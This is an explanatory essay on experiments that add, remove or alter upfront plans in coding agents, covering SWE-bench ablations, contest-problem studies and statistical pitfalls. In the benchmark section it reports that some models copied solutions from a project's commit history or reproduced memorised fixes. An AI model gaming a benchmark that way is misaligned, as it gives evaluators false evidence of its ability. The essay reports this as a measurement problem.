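# Does explicit upfront planning help coding agents? Experiments that add, remove or alter the plan

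## Plans, feedback loops and how an ablation tells them apart

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. A person describes a bug or a feature, and the agent reads the code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and stops when it judges the work complete. Some agents begin with an upfront plan, which is a written statement of what to change and in what order, produced before they edit any source code. Others start editing almost at once, run the code and use the errors to decide what to edit next. Several products offer both options. To test whether the plan adds anything that running the code would not have supplied, researchers mostly use ablation. They remove or change the plan, keep the rest of the agent fixed, and count how many tasks the agent still solves.

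### How a coding agent works

The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, prompts, memory and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and facts about the working directory, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the old one, so at the fortieth step the prompt normally contains the previous thirty-nine actions and their results. When the text grows too long for the model's context window (the most text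 it can handle in one call), Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It follows no sequence written beforehand, and uses the error messages to work out which file to open. Researchers usually call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting; a plainer name is "edit-and-test loop". Execution feedback is what the agent learns by compiling or running code (test results, compiler errors, program output).

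### Where a plan can enter

A plan can go in four places in this system, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

One place for a plan is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on every task. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-agent, an open-source research agent. Its system prompt contains a workflow plan, which is a generic procedure for all tasks of the same kind. The agent should navigate to the likely bug, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code and validate the patch. The plan is the same for every bug, so it contains no information about the current one. The harness also doesn't enforce the plan, so the model can patch first. As file contents and error messages pile up, the four steps make up a shrinking share of what the model reads.

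A task plan, by contrast, is written for one particular task and names the cause of the bug, the files to change or the design to follow. It can just be text in the context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built a version of this. The model writes a plan for the task, and the harness passes it to an otherwise unchanged edit-and-test loop. Codex has a related built-in tool, update_plan, which lets the model record a task plan and revise it midway. Revising a plan in response to results is called replanning.

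Some coding agents have a read-only planning phase. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), enforces the same restriction by giving the agent only read-only tools in plan mode. During this phase the agent writes a plan, but it may also read more of the code before its first edit than it otherwise would. An experiment that only switches plan mode on and off therefore measures the combined effect of the plan and any extra reading.

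Finally, the plan can control execution. In Oota and colleagues' full system, the model picks a planning mode and ordinary code routes the task to a program that enforces it. The "predefined" program follows a complete plan without revising it. The "sequential" program carries out a step, checks the outcome and rewrites the remaining steps if necessary. The "hierarchical" program splits the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers. The "search" program runs several candidate plans to the end and keeps the result that a judge rates highest. Each program prevents the model from departing from that structure unnoticed, though the model can still do a step badly.

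The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts planning by method rather than by place, according to whether the agent breaks the work into a linear list, follows the structure of the codebase, searches over alternatives or orchestrates several roles.

### When feedback can stand in for a plan

The argument against upfront planning is that a plan is a prediction about code the agent has not yet changed or run, while feedback is an observation. If the agent can see within seconds whether a change worked, the argument goes, prediction is wasted effort, and a wrong prediction may be worse than none because the agent then works from it.

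How widely this argument applies depends on how soon errors show up, whether any test detects them, how hard they are to undo, and how many later choices rely on them.

Take an agent that renames a function in a Java project with forty callers. The compiler refuses to build the project and lists the broken calls by file and line. Each repair is a one-word edit, and none of them depends on the others. A plan naming all forty callers would only have copied out what the compiler supplies for free. (In Python the same rename is riskier, since a broken call normally fails only when that line runs, and a caller that no test reaches stays broken.)

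An agent building an invoicing program might decide that each invoice will store a customer number and look up the address in the customer record at printing time. Every test passes, because no test includes a customer who moves house. The agent then adds a PDF export, a tax report and a search page, which all read the address the same way. When a customer later moves, all of their old invoices show the new address, with no error. The fix requires changes to the database and all three features, and the program has already overwritten some of the addresses it needs to recover. The agent might have caught the mistake if it had first written out what an invoice must still show in two years, but if it overlooked customers moving when it planned, the plan would contain the same mistake.

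Suppose, for illustration, that a plan takes five minutes of the agent's work and catches a given mistake one time in four. On tasks where the agent would otherwise make that mistake, the plan saves an average of thirty minutes if late repair takes two hours. If repair takes two minutes, as with the rename, the plan saves an average of half a minute, which is less than the five minutes spent on planning.

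The harness affects this balance too. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so undoing a bad edit takes a couple of keystrokes. The snapshots don't cover databases, outside services or deployments, so errors there can persist after the session ends. Tests also miss some errors, and Fu and colleagues list verification under incomplete feedback as an open problem in the field.

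The two examples suggest that a plan's usefulness depends less on the size of the task than on how much later work depends on early choices. The rename touches forty files and needs almost no foresight. Later work does depend on the invoice decision, even though it is only a line or two in a database definition. Size matters mainly because a larger project has more room for such choices.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

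Two benchmarks recur in the experiments on bug fixing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented one of them, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness, drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real issue (a bug report or request) from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code. Its patch must pass tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, without breaking tests that already passed. The resolution rate is the share of tasks whose patch passes all of these tests.

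The agent never sees the grading tests. Its execution feedback comes from the project's existing tests and any tests it writes itself, so the feedback is partial even in this well-equipped setting.

The developers also estimated how long each fix would take someone to work out and implement. They estimated under fifteen minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks, fifteen minutes to an hour for 259, and over an hour for 45. Researchers use these groups as a scale of difficulty, though few of the tasks are large.

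Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) complained of this problem in *SWE-Bench Pro*, noting that 161 of the Verified tasks need only a one- or two-line change. Their benchmark leaves out trivial edits and has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The reference solutions average 107.4 changed lines across 4.1 files. When they tried Agentless, a system that runs a fixed sequence of stages instead of an open loop, it had trouble with multi-file edits and scored low, so they used SWE-agent for their main comparison.

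Each task in Pro comes with a list of requirements and, where the tests need them, the names of the classes and functions to create. Deng and colleagues intended the list to specify behaviour and leave the implementation open. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that audits 100 random tasks, found that the lists frequently include implementation details that no test checks. An agent "without a plan" may therefore start with a fair part of the design already in its prompt, which makes Pro awkward for plan experiments.

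Both benchmarks became less trusted in 2026. In February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks, which means that this material was in their training data. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% had tests or descriptions flawed enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible.

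OpenAI recommended Pro instead. Deng and colleagues had tried to keep its tasks out of training data by choosing projects with licences that discourage commercial reuse and by buying private code from startups. A few months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro in June because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) adds that the labs' launch notes now carry footnotes about memorization on both benchmarks. OpenAI has not released its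 task-by-task verdicts, so other researchers cannot simply rerun their experiments on the sound tasks.

These flaws distort an ablation less than a leaderboard, because both arms run the same model on the same tasks. They mostly shrink the measured difference between the arms. A model that remembers the fix passes with or without a plan, and a model facing an impossible test fails either way. Lenient tests may do more harm here, because they let through incomplete fixes that a good plan might have prevented. The human reviewers in OpenAI's audit flagged low-coverage tests in 9.4% of Pro's public tasks. In one case from the LessWrong audit, the task was to let people register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

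Memorization can also produce a spurious difference. An agent told to first write a test that reproduces the bug may get stuck on the test, while an agent without that instruction goes straight to a fix it remembers. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened in some of the tasks their agents solved only without the plan.

### Reading a plan experiment

Deleting the written plan does not stop the model from planning. Current models reason before they act, and Codex passes that reasoning along with the tool results, so an intention formed at step three can still guide the model at step twenty. OpenDev has an optional thinking phase before each action. Oota and colleagues call their plain loop an "implicit-planning baseline", and Liu and colleagues found that agents follow much of the standard workflow unprompted. If removing the written plan makes no difference, then writing it down added nothing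 to the planning the model was already doing. That result is not evidence that planning ahead is useless in programming.

The most common difficulty in interpreting a positive result is that the arm with the plan also uses more resources. Writing a plan takes at least one extra model call, often many extra file reads, and sometimes whole extra attempts. Extra attempts raise the success rate even without a plan. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time, two independent attempts with a perfect way of picking the better one succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Real attempts tend to fail on the same hard tasks and real judges sometimes pick wrongly, so the true gain is smaller, but it can easily be as large as the effects these experiments report. The search program of Oota and colleagues runs several candidates and chooses among them, so its gains could come from the extra attempts. They set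 the same execution budgets across conditions and log model calls, tokens and completed runs, so readers can check. The fairest control gives the arm without a plan the same budget to spend on something else, such as a second attempt or the same reading phase without writing a plan.

A stronger planner causes a similar confusion. If a stronger model writes the plan, a weaker model (the executor) writes the code, and the pair beats the weaker model alone, the stronger model may have found the bug and put the answer in the plan. Oota and colleagues avoid this by normally using one model for both jobs. Another way is to change the planner and keep the executor the same, which shows how much of the gain depends on which model wrote the plan.

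A difference between the arms could still be due to chance, because agents sample their output at random and the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Both arms of an ablation attempt the same tasks, so the results should be paired by task, and the usual test for this is McNemar's. It uses only the tasks on which the arms differ. Let *b* be the number of tasks solved only with the plan and *c* the number solved only without it. If the plan makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to count toward *b* or *c*, and the statistic (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty.

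In each of two invented experiments on 500 tasks, the agent solves 230 with the plan and 210 without it, a gain of four percentage points.

| | Solved in both arms | Only with the plan | Only without it | In neither arm | McNemar statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 200 | 30 | 10 | 260 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| Experiment B | 120 | 110 | 90 | 180 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

In experiment A, it is rare for only one arm to resolve a task, and when that happens, it is the arm with the plan three times out of four. In experiment B, only one arm resolves the task in 200 cases, and it is the arm with the plan in barely more than half of them, a split that chance would produce quite often. A test that compared only the totals, 230 against 210, would give a p-value of about 0.20 for both experiments and miss this difference. Readers can't see the difference either when a paper reports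 only the two resolution rates.

When each arm ran only once, a significant difference between them is weaker evidence of a plan effect than its p-value would normally be. Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent three times on 497 Verified tasks with the same standard plan, and these identical set-ups still differed significantly on McNemar tests. If task outcomes were independent and each task had a fixed chance of success, that should happen in only about one in twenty comparisons. Something may have shifted whole runs at once, such as a change on the model provider's side. Whatever the cause, a plan arm and a no-plan arm that each ran once could differ significantly even if the plan had no effect.

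They dealt with this by keeping only the tasks that had the same outcome in all three runs, which left between 287 and 401 of the 497, depending on the model. The filter reduced the number of tasks that seemed solvable only without the plan from 34 to 4 with GPT-5 mini, from 23 to 4 with DeepSeek-V3, from 28 to 16 with Devstral-small, and from 11 to 7 with DeepSeek-R1. Most of the plan's apparent harm on those tasks was luck. Some luck still gets through the filter, since a task that an agent solves one time in five will fail all three runs about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The filter also removes borderline tasks, which may be the ones where a plan could change the outcome. Several full runs of every arm would be better, but would cost several times as much.

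## Single functions and contest problems with and without a written plan

Single functions and programming-contest problems are the smallest tasks in these experiments. The whole specification fits in the prompt, the answer is a short program, and a model can replace a failed program in seconds, so an upfront plan should save little work. But the rest of a contest solution depends on the choice of algorithm, and a plan might help a model choose a good one before it writes any code.

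### Self-planning in 2023

*Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) splits code generation into two phases. In the planning phase, the model reads eight sample problems with plans and writes a short numbered plan for a new problem. In the implementation phase, the same model reads the problem and its plan and writes the code. It doesn't run any code in either phase.

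One problem asks for the n-th Fibonacci number that is also prime. Without a plan, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 copied the first few answers from the examples in the prompt, then computed ordinary Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. When it planned, it split the problem into generating the sequence and testing for primes, listed four steps, and wrote a program with a separate function for the prime test.

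Planning raised Pass@1, the share of problems that a single generated program solves, from 48.1% to 60.3% on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 small Python problems. This relative gain of 25.4% is the largest reported. Some of it came from the sample problems in the planning prompt, because the prompt without planning had none. When given sample problems and code but no plans, the model scored 52.6%, so the plan accounts for about eight points of the gain. On MBPP, a set of simpler crowd-sourced problems, comparing against a prompt with samples reduces the gain from 5.9 points to 2.2.

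The plan helped more on harder problems. It added 6 points on the easiest group of HumanEval problems and about 19 on each of the two harder groups.

Jiang and colleagues also sampled ten programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. By that measure, the model solved 75.0% of problems without a plan and 76.3% with one, so nearly all of the plan's advantage disappeared. An agent with reliable tests could find a working program among the ten, so it would gain little from a plan.

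### When a model plans for itself

In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with much newer models, varying the planner and the executor independently. The planner read the problem and wrote a short numbered plan that covered data structures, control flow and edge cases but contained no code. The executor read the problem and the plan and wrote the program. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and the researchers generated one program from each and averaged the scores so that one lucky plan could not decide the result. In the direct arm, the model wrote one program per problem. The researchers switched off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, where a model had one. No program ran before the final grading, and no planner revised its plan.

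The study used two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench v6 and Code2Bench. LiveCodeBench v6 has 175 contest problems from January to April 2025, each requiring a complete program. The 217 tasks taken from Code2Bench each require one Python function and were built from code that developers committed between May and September 2025. Code2Bench's grader runs the function on many generated inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference version.

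The table gives Pass@1 in percent for the thirteen models that served as both planner and executor.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, direct | LiveCodeBench, own plan | Change | Code2Bench, direct | Code2Bench, own plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 24.95 | +0.38 | 24.88 | 22.58 | −2.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.57 | 26.29 | +1.72 | 24.88 | 27.04 | +2.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.00 | 30.29 | +2.29 | 32.26 | 32.41 | +0.15 |
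| Qwen3-32B | 27.43 | 31.62 | +4.19 | 29.49 | 30.57 | +1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86 | 17.14 | −1.72 | 21.20 | 18.13 | −3.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.71 | 25.14 | −0.57 | 28.57 | 25.19 | −3.38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.29 | 27.62 | −2.67 | 30.88 | 27.04 | −3.84 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23.43 | 19.43 | −4.00 | 24.88 | 18.43 | −6.45 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.14 | 25.90 | −3.24 | 28.57 | 23.35 | −5.22 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.57 | 29.52 | −3.05 | 30.41 | 28.26 | −2.15 |
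| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14 | 56.57 | −8.57 | 36.41 | 35.48 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.71 | 50.67 | −3.04 | 36.41 | 36.25 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | +1.15 | 36.87 | 41.17 | +4.30 |

On LiveCodeBench, planning raised the scores of five models and lowered those of eight, for an average change of −1.3 points. On Code2Bench, it raised four scores and lowered nine, for an average change of −1.5 points. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, since one LiveCodeBench problem is worth 0.57 points and the direct arm ran only once. With planning, GPT-5.6-Sol solved two more LiveCodeBench problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved fifteen fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance.

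Whether a model gained or lost was more closely related to its family than to its size. Qwen3 models gained in seven of their eight comparisons and GPT-5.6-Sol gained in both of its comparisons, while Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek models lost in all sixteen of theirs.

The set-up may explain some of the harm. The planning prompt forbade deliberation, self-correction and discarded approaches, and the plan could be at most 2,048 tokens long. The direct arm had 8,192 tokens, and the grader used only the last block of code, so a model could work through the problem in prose and switch approaches before the final version. Planning may therefore have forced some models to commit to an approach too early, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also did not repeat the comparison with thinking mode on, which would have given both arms more room to reason.

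In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on 83 problems from university-level contests. Each problem had an editorial, an explanation of the intended algorithm that organisers write for contestants to read afterwards. They asked the models to solve each problem directly, and also to write their own editorial and then code from it. Pass@1 averaged 23.2% without a self-written editorial and 23.1% with one. Eight models improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.8% to 45.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.9% to 45.8%.

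These results also differ from the 2023 pattern, in which planning helped most on difficult problems. With planning, the average fell from 8.0% to 6.5% on the hardest third of problems and rose from 41.3% to 43.1% on the easiest third.

To see why plans failed, an expert contestant graded 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for one contest. Fifteen described a correct algorithm, and twelve of those led to an accepted program. The other seven described algorithms that were wrong or too slow, and none led to an accepted program. Hadhoud and colleagues argue that a wrong editorial can commit the model to a flawed approach, which would explain why some models got worse. The seven failures are weak evidence for this, because a model that writes a wrong editorial might well have picked the same wrong algorithm without one.

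### Borrowing a plan from a stronger model

Plans help much more when a stronger model writes them. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B solved 24.57% of problems directly, 24.95% with its own plans and 50.10% with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. The executor, planning prompt and procedure were the same for both sets of plans, so the 25-point gain came from the content of GPT-5.6-Sol's plans rather than from merely having a plan.

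GPT-5.6-Sol's plans may have contained the answer, as a stronger planner's may in bug repair. That is especially likely here, because the hard part of a contest problem is often finding the algorithm, and the prompt asked for the data structures and the main operations in order.

Plans from a slightly weaker model lowered scores in several cases, which suggests that planning ahead is not in itself what helps. Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.29% on its own, 71.05% with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, and 50.86% with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 46.86% on its own. GPT-5.6-Sol dropped from 65.71% to 60.00% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans. The models given plans seem to have largely adopted the planner's solution, whether or not it was right.

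The older results fit this reading. Code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model in the 2023 study, scored 34.0% without a plan, 30.1% with its own plans and 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002. Code-davinci-002 itself reached 74.4% when Jiang and colleagues gave it plans derived from the reference solutions. In the contest experiment, the organisers' editorials, which explain the answer outright, raised the average across 19 models from 23.2% to 37.7%.

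The executor's skill still matters. With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, Gemma-3-4B scored only 26.10%, well below Qwen3-4B's score with the same plans. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 72.95% with them, higher than either it or GPT-5.6-Sol scored alone. Wang and colleagues describe one problem that Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed on their own. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the numbers and count how often each one would be the smallest or largest in a selection. Ministral-3-8B turned this plan into a working program, which Qwen3-8B could not do. This case was chosen as an illustration and isn't typical of the pair, since Ministral-3-8B scored 28.95% over the whole benchmark with Qwen3-8B's plans and 29.14% with no plan.

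They also trained three small executors further on ordinary coding examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 14.29% to 20.00% without a plan, but only from 34.48% to 37.33% with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. The plans may already have supplied part of what the model learned from the training.

They mainly conclude that planning and coding can be separated, because 27 of 44 mixed pairs did at least as well as the executor with its own plan. This comparison is little help in deciding whether to plan, because executors often did worse with their own plan than with none. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6-Sol could also ask it for the code, which would solve 65.71% of the problems, compared with 50.10% when Qwen3-4B codes from GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. The main reason to hand a plan to another model is to save money on the executor.

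### Adding test feedback

Wang and colleagues note that their results may not apply to systems with execution feedback or replanning. The function-level experiments that do include feedback used older or smaller models. The most useful design compares a model with neither a plan nor feedback, with a plan only, with feedback only, and with both. If feedback makes the plan redundant, the plan should help less when the model can also run tests.

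Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, with problems from CodeContests, a set of contest problems. Instead of a plan, they used reasoning prompts that asked the model, for example, to explain the problem or write out a solution in words. In every arm, the model could write up to three programs per problem, and the researchers chose one to submit based on its results on the public tests. Without feedback, the model wrote the three programs independently, while with feedback it saw which tests its last program had failed before writing the next. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

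| Model | Neither | Reasoning prompt only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 40.1 |

For the largest Llama model, reasoning lowered the score by 1.1 points without feedback and raised it by 4.7 with feedback. The two therefore seem to work better together, whereas reasoning should help less with feedback if feedback replaced planning. But in the recipe that worked best for the Llama 3.1 models, the model wrote code straight away and received a reasoning prompt only if that code failed. The last column is therefore evidence for reasoning after a failure, not for planning upfront. The reasoning scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best among the many prompts that Zheng and colleagues tried. Using two or three reasoning steps before the code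 worked no better than using one, and sometimes worked worse.

In *Enhancing LLM Code Generation*, Ashrafi, Bouktif and Mediani (2025) used an upfront plan in all four arms. One call to the model wrote the plan, and another then wrote the code. If the code failed a visible test, a debugger traced the values of its variables and the model tried to repair the code, up to four times. They ran 19 models on HumanEval and on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with many more tests.

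Averaged over all models and both benchmarks, the plan and the debugger together beat the debugger alone by 0.68 points. Most of that comes from one model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which gained 12.2 and 10.4 points on the two benchmarks. It scored only 3% on HumanEval without any aid, probably because of something other than poor programming skill. The other eighteen models gained about 0.1 points on average. A more elaborate version, with a third agent to review the code, beat the debugger alone by 0.96 points on HumanEval, but the difference was not statistically significant even at the researchers' lenient 15% threshold.

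Adding the debugger reduced the plan's effect, whether the plan had helped or hurt. On HumanEval, a plan alone raised GPT-4o's score from 86.0% to 90.9%. With the debugger, GPT-4o scored 89.6% without a plan and 90.3% with one. QwQ-Preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 53.1% to 29.9% when it had to follow a plan. With the debugger, it scored 62.8% without a plan and 64.6% with one.

These scores are noisy. GPT-4o-mini solved 87.2% of problems with the plan alone and 83.5% with the plan and debugger, even though the debugger runs only after a program fails a test. This 3.7-point drop is probably due to variation between runs, and it is several times larger than the average gain from planning. HumanEval is also easy enough that the best models in the study had little room to improve.

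Other systems combine planning with extra attempts, so their apparently large benefit may not come from planning alone. *AdaCoder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared MapCoder, which can write several plans for a problem and try them in turn, with three systems that the paper classes as non-planning, although one of them has an agent that plans. All four could test and repair their code. With six older open models on HumanEval, MapCoder solved an average of 97 problems and the others 77. The two approaches had 56 solved problems in common, so each solved some that the other missed.

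Zhu and colleagues then varied the number of plans that MapCoder could try. CodeLlama-7B solved 32.7% of the problems with no framework, 31.1% with one plan and 52.4% with five. DeepSeek-Coder-33B did much worse with one plan than with no framework (about 54% against 65%), and needed several plans to do better than it did without the framework. Extra plans helped because they let the models start again with a different program after a failed test. The models were poor at repairing their own code. Among 1,859 failed repairs, 45% left the program or its error message unchanged or returned an empty function.

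In the most recent of these experiments, *PaT*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a planner only after direct attempts had failed. They had a model write five programs and ran them on the sample tests and on tests the model had generated itself. If any program passed every test, the process stopped. If all five failed, a planner split the problem into smaller functions, and the model solved each one by the same procedure before assembling and testing the whole program. They compared this method with FunCoder, which plans first on every problem, and with writing five programs and keeping the one that passed the most sample tests. They again switched off thinking mode in the Qwen3 models.

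The table covers 500 contest problems from xCodeEval. Each cell shows the percentage solved and, in brackets, the cost as a multiple of one direct attempt's cost.

| Model | One attempt | Best of five | Plan first | Plan after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.4 (1.0) | 27.0 (4.1) | 29.0 (13.0) | 34.2 (17.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.2 (1.0) | 35.2 (3.3) | 35.0 (8.6) | 37.8 (7.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.8 (1.0) | 39.8 (3.3) | 42.4 (7.9) | 43.0 (6.0) |

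Five attempts and a few tests account for most of the improvement in the two larger models. Planning before coding cost two to three times as much as the five attempts and changed the score by −0.2 to +2.6 points. Planning after failure added 2.6 to 7.2 points to the score from five attempts, and the smallest model gained the most.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the timing. After a failure, the prompt required the planner to break the problem up, while FunCoder's prompt only presented this as an option. The extra planning also brought extra attempts at each smaller function. Yoon and colleagues did not test spending the same money on, say, ten or fifteen programs without a plan, so some of the gain may again come from trying more often. A faulty test can also send a correct program to the planner, and on HumanEval, Qwen3-4B's generated tests were free of mistakes for only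 63.4% of the problems.

The number of problems Qwen3-32B solved differed by three out of 500 depending on whether it planned before or after its first attempts, and planning afterwards cost about a quarter less. Neither approach helped much with the hardest group of 118 problems, of which the model solved two when it planned after failing and none when it planned first.

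## Bug fixing with the standard workflow plan removed or altered

Unlike a contest problem, which comes with a full specification, an issue in a large project may describe only a symptom, and the agent must find the faulty code before it can fix the bug. SWE-agent follows a four-step workflow plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), and OpenHands and Trae agent use versions of the same steps. Liu and colleagues removed or altered these steps in SWE-agent's prompt to see how many issues it would still resolve.

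They ran four models on 497 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, and Devstral-small is a 24-billion-parameter model specialised in coding. None is strong by current standards. GPT-5 mini ranks 77th, with 60.8%, on an archived leaderboard from Vals AI, a firm that tests models. Newer models may depend less on a workflow plan than these four.

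### Eight versions of the plan

| Setting | Steps in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | None |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Regression tests added | Run existing tests, navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, run existing tests again |
| Summary added | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, summarise the changes |
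| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | Standard plan, repeated every five steps of the run |

Regression tests are the project's existing tests, which show whether a patch has broken something that used to work. In the no-plan setting, the agent kept all its tools and could still run any test, but its only instruction was to change the code to meet the requirements in the issue.

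The study covers 21,120 trajectories (step-by-step records of single runs), up from 16,991 in an earlier version. That total is consistent with four models each attempting 528 tasks (497 from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro) three times with the standard plan and once in each other setting. With one run per altered plan, small differences in the results are hard to trust.

### Scoring how closely an agent follows the plan

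Since SWE-agent doesn't enforce the plan, Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each run followed it. A program labelled every action with a phase. Reading files counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program's.

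The compliance score combines three fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run.
- **Order** is the share of the plan's phases that first appear in the right relative order. It uses the longest run of phases, not necessarily adjacent, whose first appearances are in the planned sequence.
- **Fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run taken together. It falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

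The score is their geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3), so high values on two of the fractions can't fully make up for a low value on the third.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 writing and reworking a reproduction test before it had read any of the code. It read files in steps 5 to 7, first tried to patch at step 8 and first validated at step 10. All four phases appear and nothing else does, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. The plan's order is reading, reproduction, patching and validation, and these phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so order is 0.75. The compliance score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91, though the patch did not resolve the issue.

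In another example, the agent read files for three steps, edited the code and submitted its patch without running a test. Coverage and order were both 0.5 and fidelity was 1, so the run scored 0.63 even though it skipped half the plan.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean good work either. An agent that followed all four phases in order and also ran the project's existing tests would have a fidelity of 4/5 and a score of 0.93, even though running those tests is good practice. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran them unprompted under the standard plan, which lowered their scores.

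Devstral-small otherwise followed the standard plan closely. GPT-5 mini usually didn't reproduce the bug, though it did so more often on harder issues. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often skipped phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least of all.

Under the standard plan, compliance was higher overall in runs that resolved the issue. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that following the plan helps, but compliance and resolution could both depend on something else, such as the issue's difficulty. The compliance scores under four of the altered plans are another reason for caution. Each cell shows average compliance in resolved runs, then in unresolved runs.

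| Model | No reproduction | No validation | Regression tests added | Summary added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Devstral-small | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.68 / 0.44 |

For three of the models, compliance differs by at most 0.04 between successful and failed runs. Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a large difference, but many of its runs under these plans ended early because it could not call its tools properly. A run that ends after a few steps covers few phases and is unlikely to fix the bug, whether or not following the plan is useful.

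### Removing the whole plan

All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, much larger for DeepSeek-V3, and largest for DeepSeek-R1.

Much of the difference between the models is explained by what they did when the prompt contained no plan. Devstral-small still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in most runs, with some extra actions in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the same sequence, often skipping reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly read some files, edited the code and stopped. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned their own workflows in training. Devstral-small had apparently learned almost the whole standard plan, so including it in the prompt mostly repeated what the model already did.

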